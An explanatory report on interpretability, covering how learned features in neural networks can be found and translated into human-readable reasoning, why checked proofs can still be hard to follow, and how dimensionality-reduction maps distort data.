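# Translating what a model has learned from high-dimensional data into reasoning people can follow

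## What a model learns, and what it means to put it into words

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets by working through examples. The models in this report are mostly neural networks, which chain together many simple operations. A trained network may sort images, predict the shape of a protein or continue a text better than any rules a person has written. It relies on regularities in its training data, even if nobody has stated or noticed them before. These regularities make up the model's learned structure. Interpretability research tries to recover that structure in a form people can use. Its most demanding goal is a line of reasoning, an ordered series of statements in which earlier ones support later ones and the last is the conclusion.

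Researchers with full access to a network can read every parameter and record how each component responds to any input. But these numbers "don't add up to an explanation", as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts it, and they help little in predicting what the model will do with a new input.

### From pixels to internal numbers

A classifier from particle physics is a good small example. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. Many jets start from a single quark or gluon. Others start from a W boson, a heavy particle that can decay into two quarks. When the boson is moving fast enough, the sprays from the two quarks overlap and look like one jet. Baldi, Bauer and colleagues (2016), in *Jet Substructure Classification in High-Energy Physics with Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to tell the two kinds of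 jet apart. They laid a grid of 32 by 32 pixels over each simulated jet and recorded the energy in each pixel.

One jet is therefore a list of 1,024 numbers. Two numbers fix a point on a map, three fix a point in a room, and 1,024 fix a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, which is the data space of this problem. Nobody can picture such a space, but distances and angles in it follow the same formulas as on paper. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) explains the idea with photographs. Every photograph on a 50-by-50 grid is a point in 2,500 dimensions, all the cat photographs lie in some complicated region, and the classifier has to find that region's boundary. Jet images are mostly blank. *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (2024) reports that most pixels are empty in similar images from that detector.

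Training begins with random parameters, so the first boundary is useless. The computer feeds in labelled examples, compares each output with the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Baldi and colleagues used 10 million simulated jets, half a million of which they held back to decide when to stop training. Their best network had about 750,000 parameters. On 5 million fresh jets it scored 95.3% on a measure called AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen W jet a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary jet. Guessing would score 50%. A conventional classifier that combined six quantities designed by physicists reached 95.0%. The network's small lead, three pairs in a thousand, grew to eight in a thousand (94.0% against 93.2%) when the team added debris from other collisions happening at the same moment. Baldi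 and colleagues concluded that the six quantities lose some of the information in the image.

To find where the network holds that extra information, we can follow the image through its eight layers. In the first four, each unit takes input only from a small patch of the previous layer. The last four have 425 units each, and every unit produces one number, so each of these layers represents the jet as a list of 425 numbers. That list is a point in a 425-dimensional space, called a representation space. The output unit multiplies each number in the last list by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1. The boundary between the two kinds of jet is therefore flat in this last space, however tangled it was among the pixels. The earlier layers just move the points around until a flat boundary separates the two kinds reasonably well.

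### Features as directions

A flat cut has a direction, the one at right angles to it, and a jet's score depends only on how far along that direction its point lies. Many researchers suspect that networks hold other properties of the input in the same way. They call this the linear representation hypothesis. Most of the work on it concerns language models, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, state it as a sum:

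$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M$$

Here $f(x)$ is the point in representation space for the text $x$, each $a_i$ is a fixed direction, and $z_i(x)$ is a number for how strongly property $i$ is present. For a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, $z_i(x)$ would be nonzero for properties such as tennis, each player's name, a championship match, an event in England, and a decisive win. It would be zero for nearly all the others.

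A direction or pattern of this kind is called a feature. A concept is an idea that a person can name, recognise in new cases and reason with. Features and concepts need not match. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and can use very few words. That person might coin "sidewalktree", which describes the daily view concisely but is awkward for describing anything else. Similarly, a network could have a usable feature that no language has a word for.

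The sum has far more terms than the space has dimensions. Representation spaces in language models typically have a few thousand dimensions, and text has many more properties than that worth tracking. A space of 425 dimensions has room for only 425 directions that are all at right angles to one another. The extra terms can fit if the directions are only *nearly* at right angles, because there is room for an enormous number of those. On a scale where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction, two random directions in 425 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.05, which is an angle of roughly 87 degrees.

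Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. To read off feature $i$, the next layer can measure how far the point lies along $a_i$, but every other active feature adds an error in proportion to its overlap with $a_i$. A single error of 0.05 hardly matters, but ten features at full strength, each adding that much in the same direction, would shift the reading by 0.5, half of its full range. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most $k$ features are active at once and every overlap is below $\epsilon/k$, the total error stays below $\epsilon$. Random directions meet this condition once the number of neurons $d$ is of the order of $k^2 \log m$, where $m$ is the number of features. Since $d$ grows only with the logarithm of $m$, doubling the neurons squares the number of features that fit.

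Garg and colleagues also prove that, with this simple way of reading, the required number of neurons must grow almost as fast as $k^2$. A more elaborate, non-linear method could manage with about $k \log(m/k)$. So a layer may contain information that researchers and the model's own next layer cannot recover with the simple measurements they tend to use. These proofs concern how much a layer can hold, and only experiments can show whether trained networks use that capacity in this way.

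The evidence there is mixed but has recently become more encouraging. Peng and colleagues prove that if their form of the hypothesis holds, the list of features is essentially unique, which would give a translator a definite target. But sparse autoencoders (small networks that search for such features) have often returned different lists when researchers changed only the random starting point. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two large language-embedding models. About 70% of the features in those with roughly 4,000 reappeared in every larger one. This is a good deal of stability, but nearly a third of the features had no match in at least one larger autoencoder.

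Some structure does not lie along single directions. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, examined how language models represent time and found circles, lines and clusters, depending on the property. The days of the week form a circle, which makes sense for something that repeats. Networks can also use such shapes to compute. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, trained a tiny network on two tasks, one of them addition on a 53-hour clock, and found that it did the addition with two circles. When they removed the curved part of its internal activity, performance on the addition fell to chance, while the other task was almost unaffected. In three full-sized language models, however, the same team found that the straight-line parts carry most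 of the readable content. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that directions approximate many readable features well, although the claim that every feature is a clean direction is "almost certainly false". Directions are therefore a sensible place to start looking.

### The stages of a translation

Suppose a physicist wants to turn what the jet classifier has learned into an argument. She first has to find structure, perhaps a direction among the 425 numbers along which W jets score high. Then she has to name it, which she might do by looking at the jets that score highest and seeing that their energy falls into two separate clumps. Next, she has to arrange the argument. A W boson decays into two quarks, which leave two clumps of energy, and this jet has two clumps and about the right mass, so it probably came from a W. Last, she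 has to check the argument against the network and what physicists know about jets. The example is invented, but work on translation generally has these four parts, and a method that does one well may not help at all with another.

Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, divides the job a little differently. She first decides what the explanation is for and who will read it. She then locates knowledge inside the model, verifies that it influences the model's behaviour, and puts it into a form people can understand. She verifies this influence because a network can encode many features by chance and never use them. Finding "two clumps" among the internal numbers, for example, would not show that the classifier relies on the clumps. Schut presents her results mainly as typical examples of a concept, which an expert can learn from. Arranging several concepts into an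 argument is a further, less developed step.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and truth about the world

An explanation of a model can be right in three senses. It has fidelity if it gives the same outputs as the model, faithfulness if it describes the process that actually produced those outputs, and what Schut calls realism if what it says holds in nature. Schut points out that which one matters most depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone looking for signs of disease in medical data needs realism, while someone checking a model for deceptive behaviour needs faithfulness.

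A matching score is not enough to establish fidelity. The classifier built on six quantities came within 0.3 points of the network, but the two might still disagree about individual jets. For this reason, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2021), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, count how often two classifiers rank the same pair of jets in the same order, including the pairs that both get wrong.

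Even perfect agreement on outputs would not show that an account describes the model's process, because two different calculations can give the same answers. An account can also have faithfulness without fidelity if it correctly identifies one feature the model uses but that feature alone predicts the output poorly. Direct tests of the process can be hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers sometimes have strong evidence that a language model stores a concept in one place, and then manage to change what the model does with the concept by editing a different place. Heat maps mark the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, but they may not show which features in those parts the model used. *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical images, warns that a model reading photographs of the eye for glaucoma could focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature within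 it.

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still be wrong about the world. Baldi and colleagues trained their classifier only on simulated jets, and they caution that what it learned is limited by the validity of the simulation. Even a fully faithful account of the classifier could therefore describe the simulator's mistakes.

For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. They first used a network trained on everyday photographs to turn each X-ray into 2,048 numbers. The images clustered in this representation mainly by the scanner that had taken them. Models trained on the images could identify the scanner with an AUC of 1.00, a perfect score, and detect fractures with an AUC of 0.78.

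The team then rebuilt the test set so that patients with and without fractures were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls. The fracture AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also balanced hospital variables such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order "priority", it dropped to 0.52, indistinguishable from guessing. A smaller test set chosen at random gave 0.77, so the drop did not come from having fewer images. The image model had mostly been detecting patient characteristics and how the hospital had handled the case.

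The explanation "the score rises when the image carries traces of the scanners and procedures that fracture patients tend to get" would describe this model correctly, but it would be wrong as a description of what a broken hip looks like. The balancing test does not show how much each variable contributed. The problem is not inevitable, since another group's hip-fracture model kept an AUC of 0.99 when Badgeley and colleagues put it through a similar test with fewer variables to balance.

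Researchers at Dartmouth Health trained models that could "predict" from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. One of the researchers, Brandon Hill, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) that people want to assume such a model sees what "a human would see if we only had just better vision". *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that chest X-ray models owed most of their performance to shortcuts rather than signs of disease. It also found that data from other hospitals can contain the same shortcuts, so testing a model there doesn't always expose the problem.

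### Why scientists want the translation

Catching errors like these is the most practical reason. Faucett and colleagues list it first, saying that physicists must validate that the information a network uses is physical and did not come from the training samples. Physicists also want to estimate uncertainties, which is easier with a few measurable quantities than with a thousand pixels. A simpler classifier runs faster and needs less memory. If the network has found something real that physicists overlooked, they would also like to know what it is.

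Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue in *Explainable AI* that science requires causes and mechanisms because these let people justify a conclusion, verify it and design the next test. They therefore see the opacity of powerful models as "in direct conflict with the scientific method". They would give up some accuracy for a mechanism that generalises, and they cite Kepler, whose ellipses, by their account, fitted the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's system but led to much more progress. They also concede that explanations can be illusory, particularly when they imitate human reasoning, so the checking stage is necessary.

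Much useful science is done without putting what a model has learned into words. Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, grants that having a model's results without its principles is "frequently satisfactory", and may be all that anyone wanted. He cites weather forecasting and protein folding, where learned models have in some cases beaten methods built on human theory. The AlphaFold database contains predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, observes that such models often predict accurately without the explicit theories that science has traditionally favoured. Schut also says interpretability is "not universally necessary".

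This seems right when people can check each prediction, as they can with tomorrow's weather. It is much less reassuring for the hip X-rays, where the ordinary test score looked respectable until someone examined what produced it. Prediction is also only part of science. King notes that a predictive model does not necessarily form explanatory hypotheses or design the experiment that would decide between them.

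Vinuesa and colleagues are optimistic that complicated discoveries can be explained. People run nuclear reactors and assemble aircraft through steps that are each explainable, and a complicated discovery might be broken down the same way. They add that mastering the whole can still require substantial expertise. A reader may accept every step and still be unable to follow the argument as a whole.

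## Why clear steps can add up to reasoning that is hard to follow

The last calculation in the jet classifier, for example, is a weighted sum of 425 numbers. Anyone with a calculator can check each multiplication, and together they determine the score, but someone who worked through all 425 would learn nothing about W bosons.

Most research on this problem concerns mathematical proofs, where it is easiest to isolate. A proof shows which statements support which, and if it is written in a language such as Lean, a program can confirm that every step is valid. If a mathematician can't follow a proof that has been checked this way, the cause is something other than a faulty step. She may have too much to remember, or lack a name for an idea that keeps recurring. The argument may use an approach she doesn't recognise, or she may not see why anyone would take these steps. These causes often occur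 together, and researchers have tested few of the proposed remedies on readers.

### How much a reader has to remember

*Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah, 2026) compares reading a proof to watching a lecturer at a chalkboard. The lecturer writes up each result and erases it once nothing later depends on it. The size of the board limits how many results can stay up at once, but even a small board can overwhelm the audience if it is cluttered for the whole lecture.

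To measure this, they draw the proof as a network, with an arrow from each statement to every statement that uses it directly. They then play a "pebbling game" on the network. A pebble on a statement means that the reader has to remember it. A statement can receive a pebble only when everything it directly relies on has one. As soon as the proof has reached every statement that uses it, its pebble comes off. The working-memory load at any point is the number of pebbles on the network. If $P_t$ is the set of statements with pebbles after step $t$, then

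$$\text{peak load} = \max_t |P_t|, \qquad \text{cumulative load} = \sum_t |P_t|.$$

One of their examples has five statements, A to E, and an everyday argument can have the same structure:

- A: It is raining.
- B: Today is Saturday.
- C: If today is Saturday, rain means no match.
- D: Rain means no match (from B and C).
- E: There is no match (from A and D).

| Step | Held in mind, order A, B, C, D, E | Load | Held in mind, order B, C, D, A, E | Load |
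|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | B | 1 |
| 2 | A, B | 2 | B, C | 2 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 3 | D | 1 |
| 4 | A, D | 2 | D, A | 2 |
| 5 | E | 1 | E | 1 |
| Total | | 9 | | 7 |

Both orders contain the same statements and are equally valid. In the order A, B, C, D, E, the reader learns about the rain at the start and has to remember it until the end, which gives a peak load of 3 and a cumulative load of 9. In the order B, C, D, A, E, the reader learns about the rain just before it matters, which gives a peak load of 2 and a cumulative load of 7.

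Trying every order is infeasible for long proofs, so Lindsay and colleagues use a rule of thumb. When a statement depends on several branches of argument, they put the heaviest branch first, so the reader has to remember its result only while reading the lighter ones. They applied this to the main library of Metamath, a proof checker that stores steps in an order chosen for fast checking. In Metamath's proof that there is no largest prime, the first step introduces an assumption that nothing uses until step 48. The new order moves it to step 47. This and other moves reduce the peak load from 9 to 6 and the cumulative load from 224 to 137, without changing the proof's length.

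The gains across all 47,248 proofs were smaller. In the 29,338 proofs where each result supports only one later step, the average peak load fell by 12%, but the median improvement was zero. In the other 17,910, where some results support several later steps, the average peak load fell by 24% and the average cumulative load by 25%, though the cumulative load rose in about 4% of these proofs. Computing new orders for the whole library took less than four seconds.

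Psychologists commonly estimate that people can keep only about four unrelated items in mind at once. The median Metamath proof has a peak load of 5, and the proof about primes still reaches 6 after reordering. Readers can look back up the page, so four is not a hard limit. Lindsay and colleagues did not test readers, and they describe their measures as proxies. They count "n is even" and a formula half a page long as one item each. They also assume that someone has already decided what to keep on the board, whereas a person reading alone has to guess which results will matter later.

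It isn't clear whether cumulative or peak load matters more. In one proof, the new order cut the cumulative load from 31 to 27 but raised the peak from 3 to 4. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that a brief spike could be worth accepting for a lower cumulative load, which is plausible but also untested.

Karol Pąk, who was the first to study how the order of steps affects legibility, works from the simpler principle that a premise should appear soon before the step that needs it. The two approaches can conflict. In another Metamath proof, the new order reduced both loads but slightly increased the average distance between a premise and its use. Pąk (2014) expects readable proofs to be easier to maintain, as readable computer programs are. He and Aleksy Schubert also tested step order with human readers, in an experiment they presented in 2016 as work in progress. For now, the case for reordering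 rests mostly on counts of what a reader would have to remember.

Reasoning can be hard to follow even when the reader has little to remember. To follow the jet classifier's 425 multiplications, the reader needs to keep in mind only the running total and the next product. The sum is still hard to learn from because nobody has said what the 425 numbers stand for.

### Missing definitions

A familiar group counts as one item, which makes the limit of about four less severe. Someone who knows the word "prime" can hold it as a single idea, while someone who doesn't has to remember "a whole number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide exactly" and work through it again each time it comes up.

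Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression Is All You Need*, argue that this kind of shortening is what distinguishes the mathematics people value from the vast number of other valid deductions. They measured it in Mathlib, a library of about 460,000 definitions and theorems written in Lean. The wrapped length of an entry is the number of words and symbols in it as a person would write it. To find the unwrapped length, they replace every defined term with its definition, do the same to the terms in that definition, and continue until only primitive symbols are left. If an entry $u$ mentions the entries $v_1, \dots, v_k$, and mentions $v_i$ a total of $w_i$ times, its unwrapped length is

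$$|u| = w_1|v_1| + w_2|v_2| + \dots + w_k|v_k|,$$

where each primitive has length 1. Suppose that every entry simply mentions the one below it twice. Each entry is then only two words long, but the unwrapped length doubles at every level. It reaches 1,024 after ten levels and about $10^{90}$ after 300.

Mathlib behaves much like this. Its definitions are nested up to about 300 levels deep. The median wrapped length stays between roughly 50 and 120 at almost every depth, while the unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level. The longest entry, from algebraic geometry, would unwrap to about $10^{104}$ symbols. Another entry has a wrapped length of 9 and an unwrapped length of about $2 \times 10^{54}$. Every symbol in these unwrapped versions would be elementary, but they would be too long for anyone to read.

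Ordinary numerals work in a similar way, and Aksenov and colleagues prove a theorem about them. With only a stroke for "one", writing 999,999 takes 999,999 strokes. Adding five symbols, for ten, a hundred and so on up to a hundred thousand, reduces this to 54 marks, nine of each kind. One more symbol, for a million, extends the range tenfold and requires at most nine more marks. In general, with symbols for the powers of $b$, $s$ marks are enough to write any number up to about $b^{s/(b-1)}$. Naming a few well-chosen numbers therefore exponentially extends the range we can write.

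This works for numbers because the order of the strokes doesn't matter. Aksenov and colleagues also studied strings of letters where order matters and any sequence is allowed. Even if the number of named strings grows as a power of their length, the names can shorten the hardest strings only by a constant factor. Mathlib looks much more like the numerals, and Aksenov and colleagues conclude that human mathematics occupies a small region of formal mathematics where definitions work unusually well.

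That conclusion is about a library and doesn't establish what readers find easy. Mathlib's structure partly reflects the Lean language and its contributors' choices. Aksenov and colleagues could not identify which entries are mainly responsible for the compression, and call finding them a central problem. A definition also has to be learned before it saves any effort, so the entry with a wrapped length of 9 is short only for people who already know what its words mean.

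Length may still be a useful guide to how hard a proof is to follow, if we measure it against what readers already know. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) proposes judging a proof by its size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. He points out that an AI system can make a proof longer and harder to understand by failing to define a recurring pattern. Each occurrence may be clear, but the reader has to notice that they are the same. Letovsky says he is not a mathematician; his 1980s doctoral thesis was on how people and machines understand computer programs.

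People may not want the definition that shortens a finished proof the most. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) asked 60 people to rebuild patterns on a 10-by-10 grid out of basic shapes and operations. Participants could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" to reuse later. For half of them, each new pattern extended an earlier one, while the other half saw patterns in groups of four that shared a hidden component. People tended to save helpers that suited later patterns. Programs that chose helpers by how well they shortened past solutions did not reproduce this. Grid patterns are very different from proofs, but mathematicians also seem to value a definition for what they can do with it next.

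Neural networks make the problem worse because some of their features may match no concept that people have, as in the invented example "sidewalktree". A translator can describe such a feature in full every time, which makes the explanation long, or coin a word and teach it, which gives the reader more to learn at the start.

### Unfamiliar routes

Even if the right definitions and theorems exist, an argument may not use them. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek treatise that builds geometry and number theory from a few assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model received the statement, without Euclid's proof, and a list of the definitions, postulates, common notions (Euclid's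 general assumptions) and earlier propositions it could cite.

The team compared the models' citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation. They measured the overlap between two proofs by dividing the number of items both cite by the number that at least one cites. The average overlap was 0.37 between Opus and Heath, and 0.68 between two runs of Opus. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Heath's. The propositions Opus cited also tended to come from earlier in the book. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up".

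Proposition 18 of Book 5 shows the difference. It states that if $a$ is to $b$ as $c$ is to $d$, then $a+b$ is to $b$ as $c+d$ is to $d$. For example, 2 is to 3 as 4 is to 6, so 5 is to 3 as 10 is to 6. The proof in Heath's version starts by assuming that the conclusion is false, then derives a contradiction using three earlier propositions. One of these is the same rule in reverse, from the sums back to the parts, so a reader who remembers it can see roughly where the argument is heading.

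The AI proof cites none of the three, so its overlap with Heath's is zero. It starts from Euclid's definition of equal ratios, which says that $a$ is to $b$ as $c$ is to $d$ if, for all positive whole numbers $m$ and $n$, comparing $ma$ with $nb$ gives the same result (greater, equal or less) as comparing $mc$ with $nd$. A direct check from this definition has to show that comparing $m(a+b)$ with $nb$ gives the same result as comparing $m(c+d)$ with $nd$. If $n$ is no larger than $m$, the first quantity is greater in both comparisons. Otherwise, we can subtract $mb$ from both sides of the first comparison and $md$ from both sides of the second. This leaves $ma$ against $(n-m)b$ and $mc$ against $(n-m)d$, and these two comparisons agree because $a$ is to $b$ as $c$ is to $d$.

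Starting from the foundations isn't always a fault, and many modern readers would probably find the direct check easier than the proof by contradiction. But spelling everything out can make the whole proof harder to read even when it makes each step clearer, because the reader may have to work through a dozen steps to discover that they amount to a theorem she already knew. In the Opus proofs that took a different route from Heath's, 47% of the additional citations were to material that Heath's proof also depended on, directly or indirectly. Opus was often rebuilding results that Heath could cite. Heath's proofs average 314 words, compared with 375 for Astra's, 568 for Opus's and 702 for Fable's. *In the Hand of the Beholder*, an experiment on how to present logical proofs, cites earlier evidence that proofs should not contain too many trivial steps.

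The headline numbers probably exaggerate how strange the AI proofs are. The 0.68 comes from comparing a model with itself, and the 0.37 from comparing it with a single book. Without other human proofs, we can't tell how much two mathematicians' proofs would overlap. The models also had to list everything they used, whereas Heath often leaves postulates and common notions unstated, which must account for some of the gap between 40% and 13%. The team used an AI judge to classify the proofs, and human experts checked some of its work. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed the same logical path as Heath's, with more or less detail in the citations, and only 27% took a different one. The share that took a different path was 7% for Fable and 35% for Astra.

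Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions, but this had a negligible effect on the overlap with Heath. Showing it the earlier theorems in a separate table raised the overlap slightly, but 42–48% of its citations were still to the foundations. Training on human-written proofs might help more, but they did not try it.

Opus took a different route much more often on harder material. It did so in 10% of the proofs where Heath's text was shortest and 69% of those where it was longest. If this holds in research mathematics, the most important AI proofs would also be the least familiar. However, Li and colleagues studied only Euclid and did not measure how well anyone understood the proofs.

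### Steps without a reason

Some primes, such as 3, 7 and 11, leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. To prove that there are infinitely many, suppose that a finite list contains them all. Let $M$ be 4 times the product of the primes on the list, minus 1. Then $M$ is odd and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Odd primes leave a remainder of either 1 or 3, and a product of primes that all leave 1 would also leave 1. So $M$ has at least one prime factor that leaves 3, and this factor must be on the list. But every prime on the list divides $M+1$, so none of them can divide $M$. This contradiction shows that no finite list can contain all such primes.

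This proof is short, uses familiar definitions and requires readers to remember little. But a reader may accept every line and still wonder where $M$ came from. The proof leaves out the reason for choosing it, which is that we want a number that no prime on the list divides but that must have a factor of the kind we are listing. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 1 achieves both.

Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that most people want to know why the steps of a proof follow in one order rather than another, as well as whether they are correct. Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, turn this into a definition, in which understanding a proof means reconstructing its plan. They represent the plan as a tree. The goal of proving the theorem is at the top and branches into smaller goals, which branch again until each one needs only a single inference. The reader has to recover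 the tree and see how someone could reasonably have chosen each set of smaller goals. For the primes, the tree contains "construct $M$", "show that it has a factor of the right kind" and "show that this factor is not on the list". Someone who checks only the individual inferences sees just the lowest level of the tree. Hamami and Morris support their account with philosophical argument and a case study, and it fits what mathematicians report about their own understanding.

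Correct lines are so easy to produce that a line's correctness explains very little about why it is in a proof. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) gives the example of joining every pair of statements in a set of true ones with "and", then repeating the process with the results. Ignoring small factors, ten statements become 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. All of these are true, but none is worth reading. A proof selects a few lines from an enormous number of valid ones, and the reader wants to know what guided the selection.

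Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos for the public, contrasts a proof with a "motivated explanation" in *If math is more than proof* (2026). A proof can begin with definitions, but a motivated explanation may introduce a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it addresses. It can also begin with a natural idea that fails and then repair it, whereas every statement in a proof must be correct. And it should explain why the theorem was worth asking about. Sanderson suggests testing an explanation by going through its new ideas one by one and asking whether it is clear where each came from. He concedes that the answer is partly a matter of judgement, and that motivated explanations will never have an equivalent of Lean, the software that checks proofs.

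One form he recommends is "discovery fiction", Michael Nielsen's term for a plausible story of how someone could have arrived at an idea, whether or not anyone did. An invented history is harmless for a theorem, since the proof is valid regardless, but it is riskier for a trained model. A satisfying story of how someone might have reached the model's prediction can be wrong about how the model reached it, and therefore unfaithful.

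Some of the best evidence on whether readers benefit from seeing the plan comes from a test of "structured proofs", a format Uri Leron proposed in 1983. A structured proof starts with a summary of the main ideas and leaves the details to lower levels. Between levels, a passage called an elevator may explain why the proof proceeds as it does. Leron's example was the theorem about primes that leave a remainder of 3, and the elevator explained the choice of $M$.

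Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, gave students either a structured or an ordinary version of the same proof. Readers of the structured version were better at recognising a good summary of the proof. They were somewhat worse at explaining why particular claims held, applying the ideas elsewhere and illustrating them with examples, although most of these differences were not statistically significant. In interviews, many students complained that structured proofs "jumped around" and made them search different parts of the text. The format made the plan visible but, contrary to Pąk's principle, separated claims from their support.

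This test was not very favourable to the format, because the students read the proofs only once, soon before answering questions, and were not used to the layout. Two reviewers of the study, and many people who heard talks about it, also thought the structured proof about primes was needlessly complicated. Still, the result suggests that explaining the plan of a proof may have drawbacks.

### What better writing can fix

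Memory load is the easiest problem to reduce. A program can reorder the steps without understanding them, and a writer can repeat an earlier result just before it is needed. Better writing can also largely fix missing motives, provided someone knows the reason for each step. If a machine found the proof and left no usable record of why it tried each step, a person or another program has to work out a reason afterwards.

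An argument that takes an unfamiliar route can be made somewhat easier to follow. When some of its steps re-prove a known theorem, an editor can replace them with a citation. Letovsky suggests that a proof may have equivalent versions that are easier to understand than the one a model found. But if the argument is new, replacing it with a familiar one would lose what made it interesting.

Readers can also improve. *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* found that training students to explain a proof to themselves helps them understand it, and points out that students who read proofs ineffectively may still be capable of reading them well. Adding help to the page is less reliable. Fuller and colleagues describe an earlier study of "e-proofs", which highlighted a proof's logical connections on a screen and let students request explanations. Students who used them did no better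 than those who read the same proof as plain text, and significantly worse than those who heard it in a lecture.

Better writing can't make up for a missing concept. Someone has to find a definition for the recurring pattern, and readers then have to learn it, which is worthwhile mainly if they will meet the pattern again. Sometimes there may be no suitable definition. Aksenov and colleagues give the example of a long list of true-or-false conditions that cannot all hold at once. Most researchers believe that, for a typical list, any proof of this must be exponentially long and essentially has to try every combination of values. With 50 variables there are about $10^{15}$ combinations. Each would be trivial to check, but no choice of definitions would greatly reduce the number of checks.

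We don't yet know how much of what neural networks learn is like this. The jet classifier is encouraging because six quantities that physicists had already named worked nearly as well as a network that used all 1,024 pixels. The network's small advantage might come from one more quantity that nobody has thought of yet, or from thousands of tiny corrections with nothing in common.

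## Flattening high-dimensional data into maps

If nobody knows what the jet classifier's 425 internal numbers stand for, researchers can still map them. The map shows each jet as a dot, in a layout meant to keep jets with similar internal numbers close together. Researchers use the same methods to map raw data and the internal activity of networks. The maps are especially common in single-cell biology, where researchers describe each cell by the activity levels of thousands of genes, and biologists have argued about them the most.

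### How the maps are made

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest of the common methods. It finds the direction in which the data points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. It then plots each point by its position along these two directions, so the map leaves out any variation in the others.

How much variance (a measure of spread) a two-dimensional map keeps depends on the data. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) compared six methods in a review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*. For 23,800 mouse brain cells, two principal components captured 49% of the variance left after routine preprocessing, and the map showed the three major classes of cell. For 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into lists of 768 numbers, two components captured 6.6%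 and the map was a blur.

Two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, mostly give up on distances and try to keep each point's neighbours. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) set out the steps of t-SNE in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. For each point $i$, the program gives every other point $j$ a neighbour score,

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)},$$

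where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the points in the original data. The scores around each point add up to 1. The program chooses the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point, so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. It averages the scores in the two directions to get $p_{ij}$. It also computes a score $q_{ij}$ for each pair of dots on the page, from a formula that falls off more slowly with distance. Then it moves the dots around to reduce

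$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

This total is large when close neighbours (high $p$) end up far apart on the page (low $q$). Putting two unrelated points close together adds much less to it.

In UMAP too, neighbours attract each other and all dots repel each other until the layout settles, but the attraction is stronger and the clusters are tighter. Both methods sorted the Wikipedia paragraphs into recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics. With the brain cells, they showed about a dozen families but no longer showed how these families grouped into the three major classes.

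### Why some distortion is unavoidable

Three dots on a page can all be the same distance apart if they form an equilateral triangle, but four can't. The best arrangement of four is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides. So if four cell types all differ equally from one another, any flat map will show some pairs as more alike than others. A space of 425 dimensions has room for 426 points that are all the same distance apart. On a page, 100 of those points would take up so much room that the farthest pair would be about ten times as far apart as the closest.

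Distances in high-dimensional data tend to be similar to one another, so methods that try to preserve every distance often produce a shapeless disc.

Even a map that only has to preserve neighbours can fail. Suppose two dots count as neighbours if they are less than a centimetre apart. A cell that resembles six others, none of which resemble each other, can't be drawn correctly, because at most five dots fit within a centimetre of it while staying at least a centimetre from one another. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves a general version of this. For almost every possible pattern of neighbours among $n$ points, the number of dimensions required grows with $\log n$. The same is true of typical patterns with clear clusters. Real data may have patterns that need fewer dimensions than these typical ones, so the theorem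 doesn't show how bad a particular map is.

### The dispute over single-cell maps

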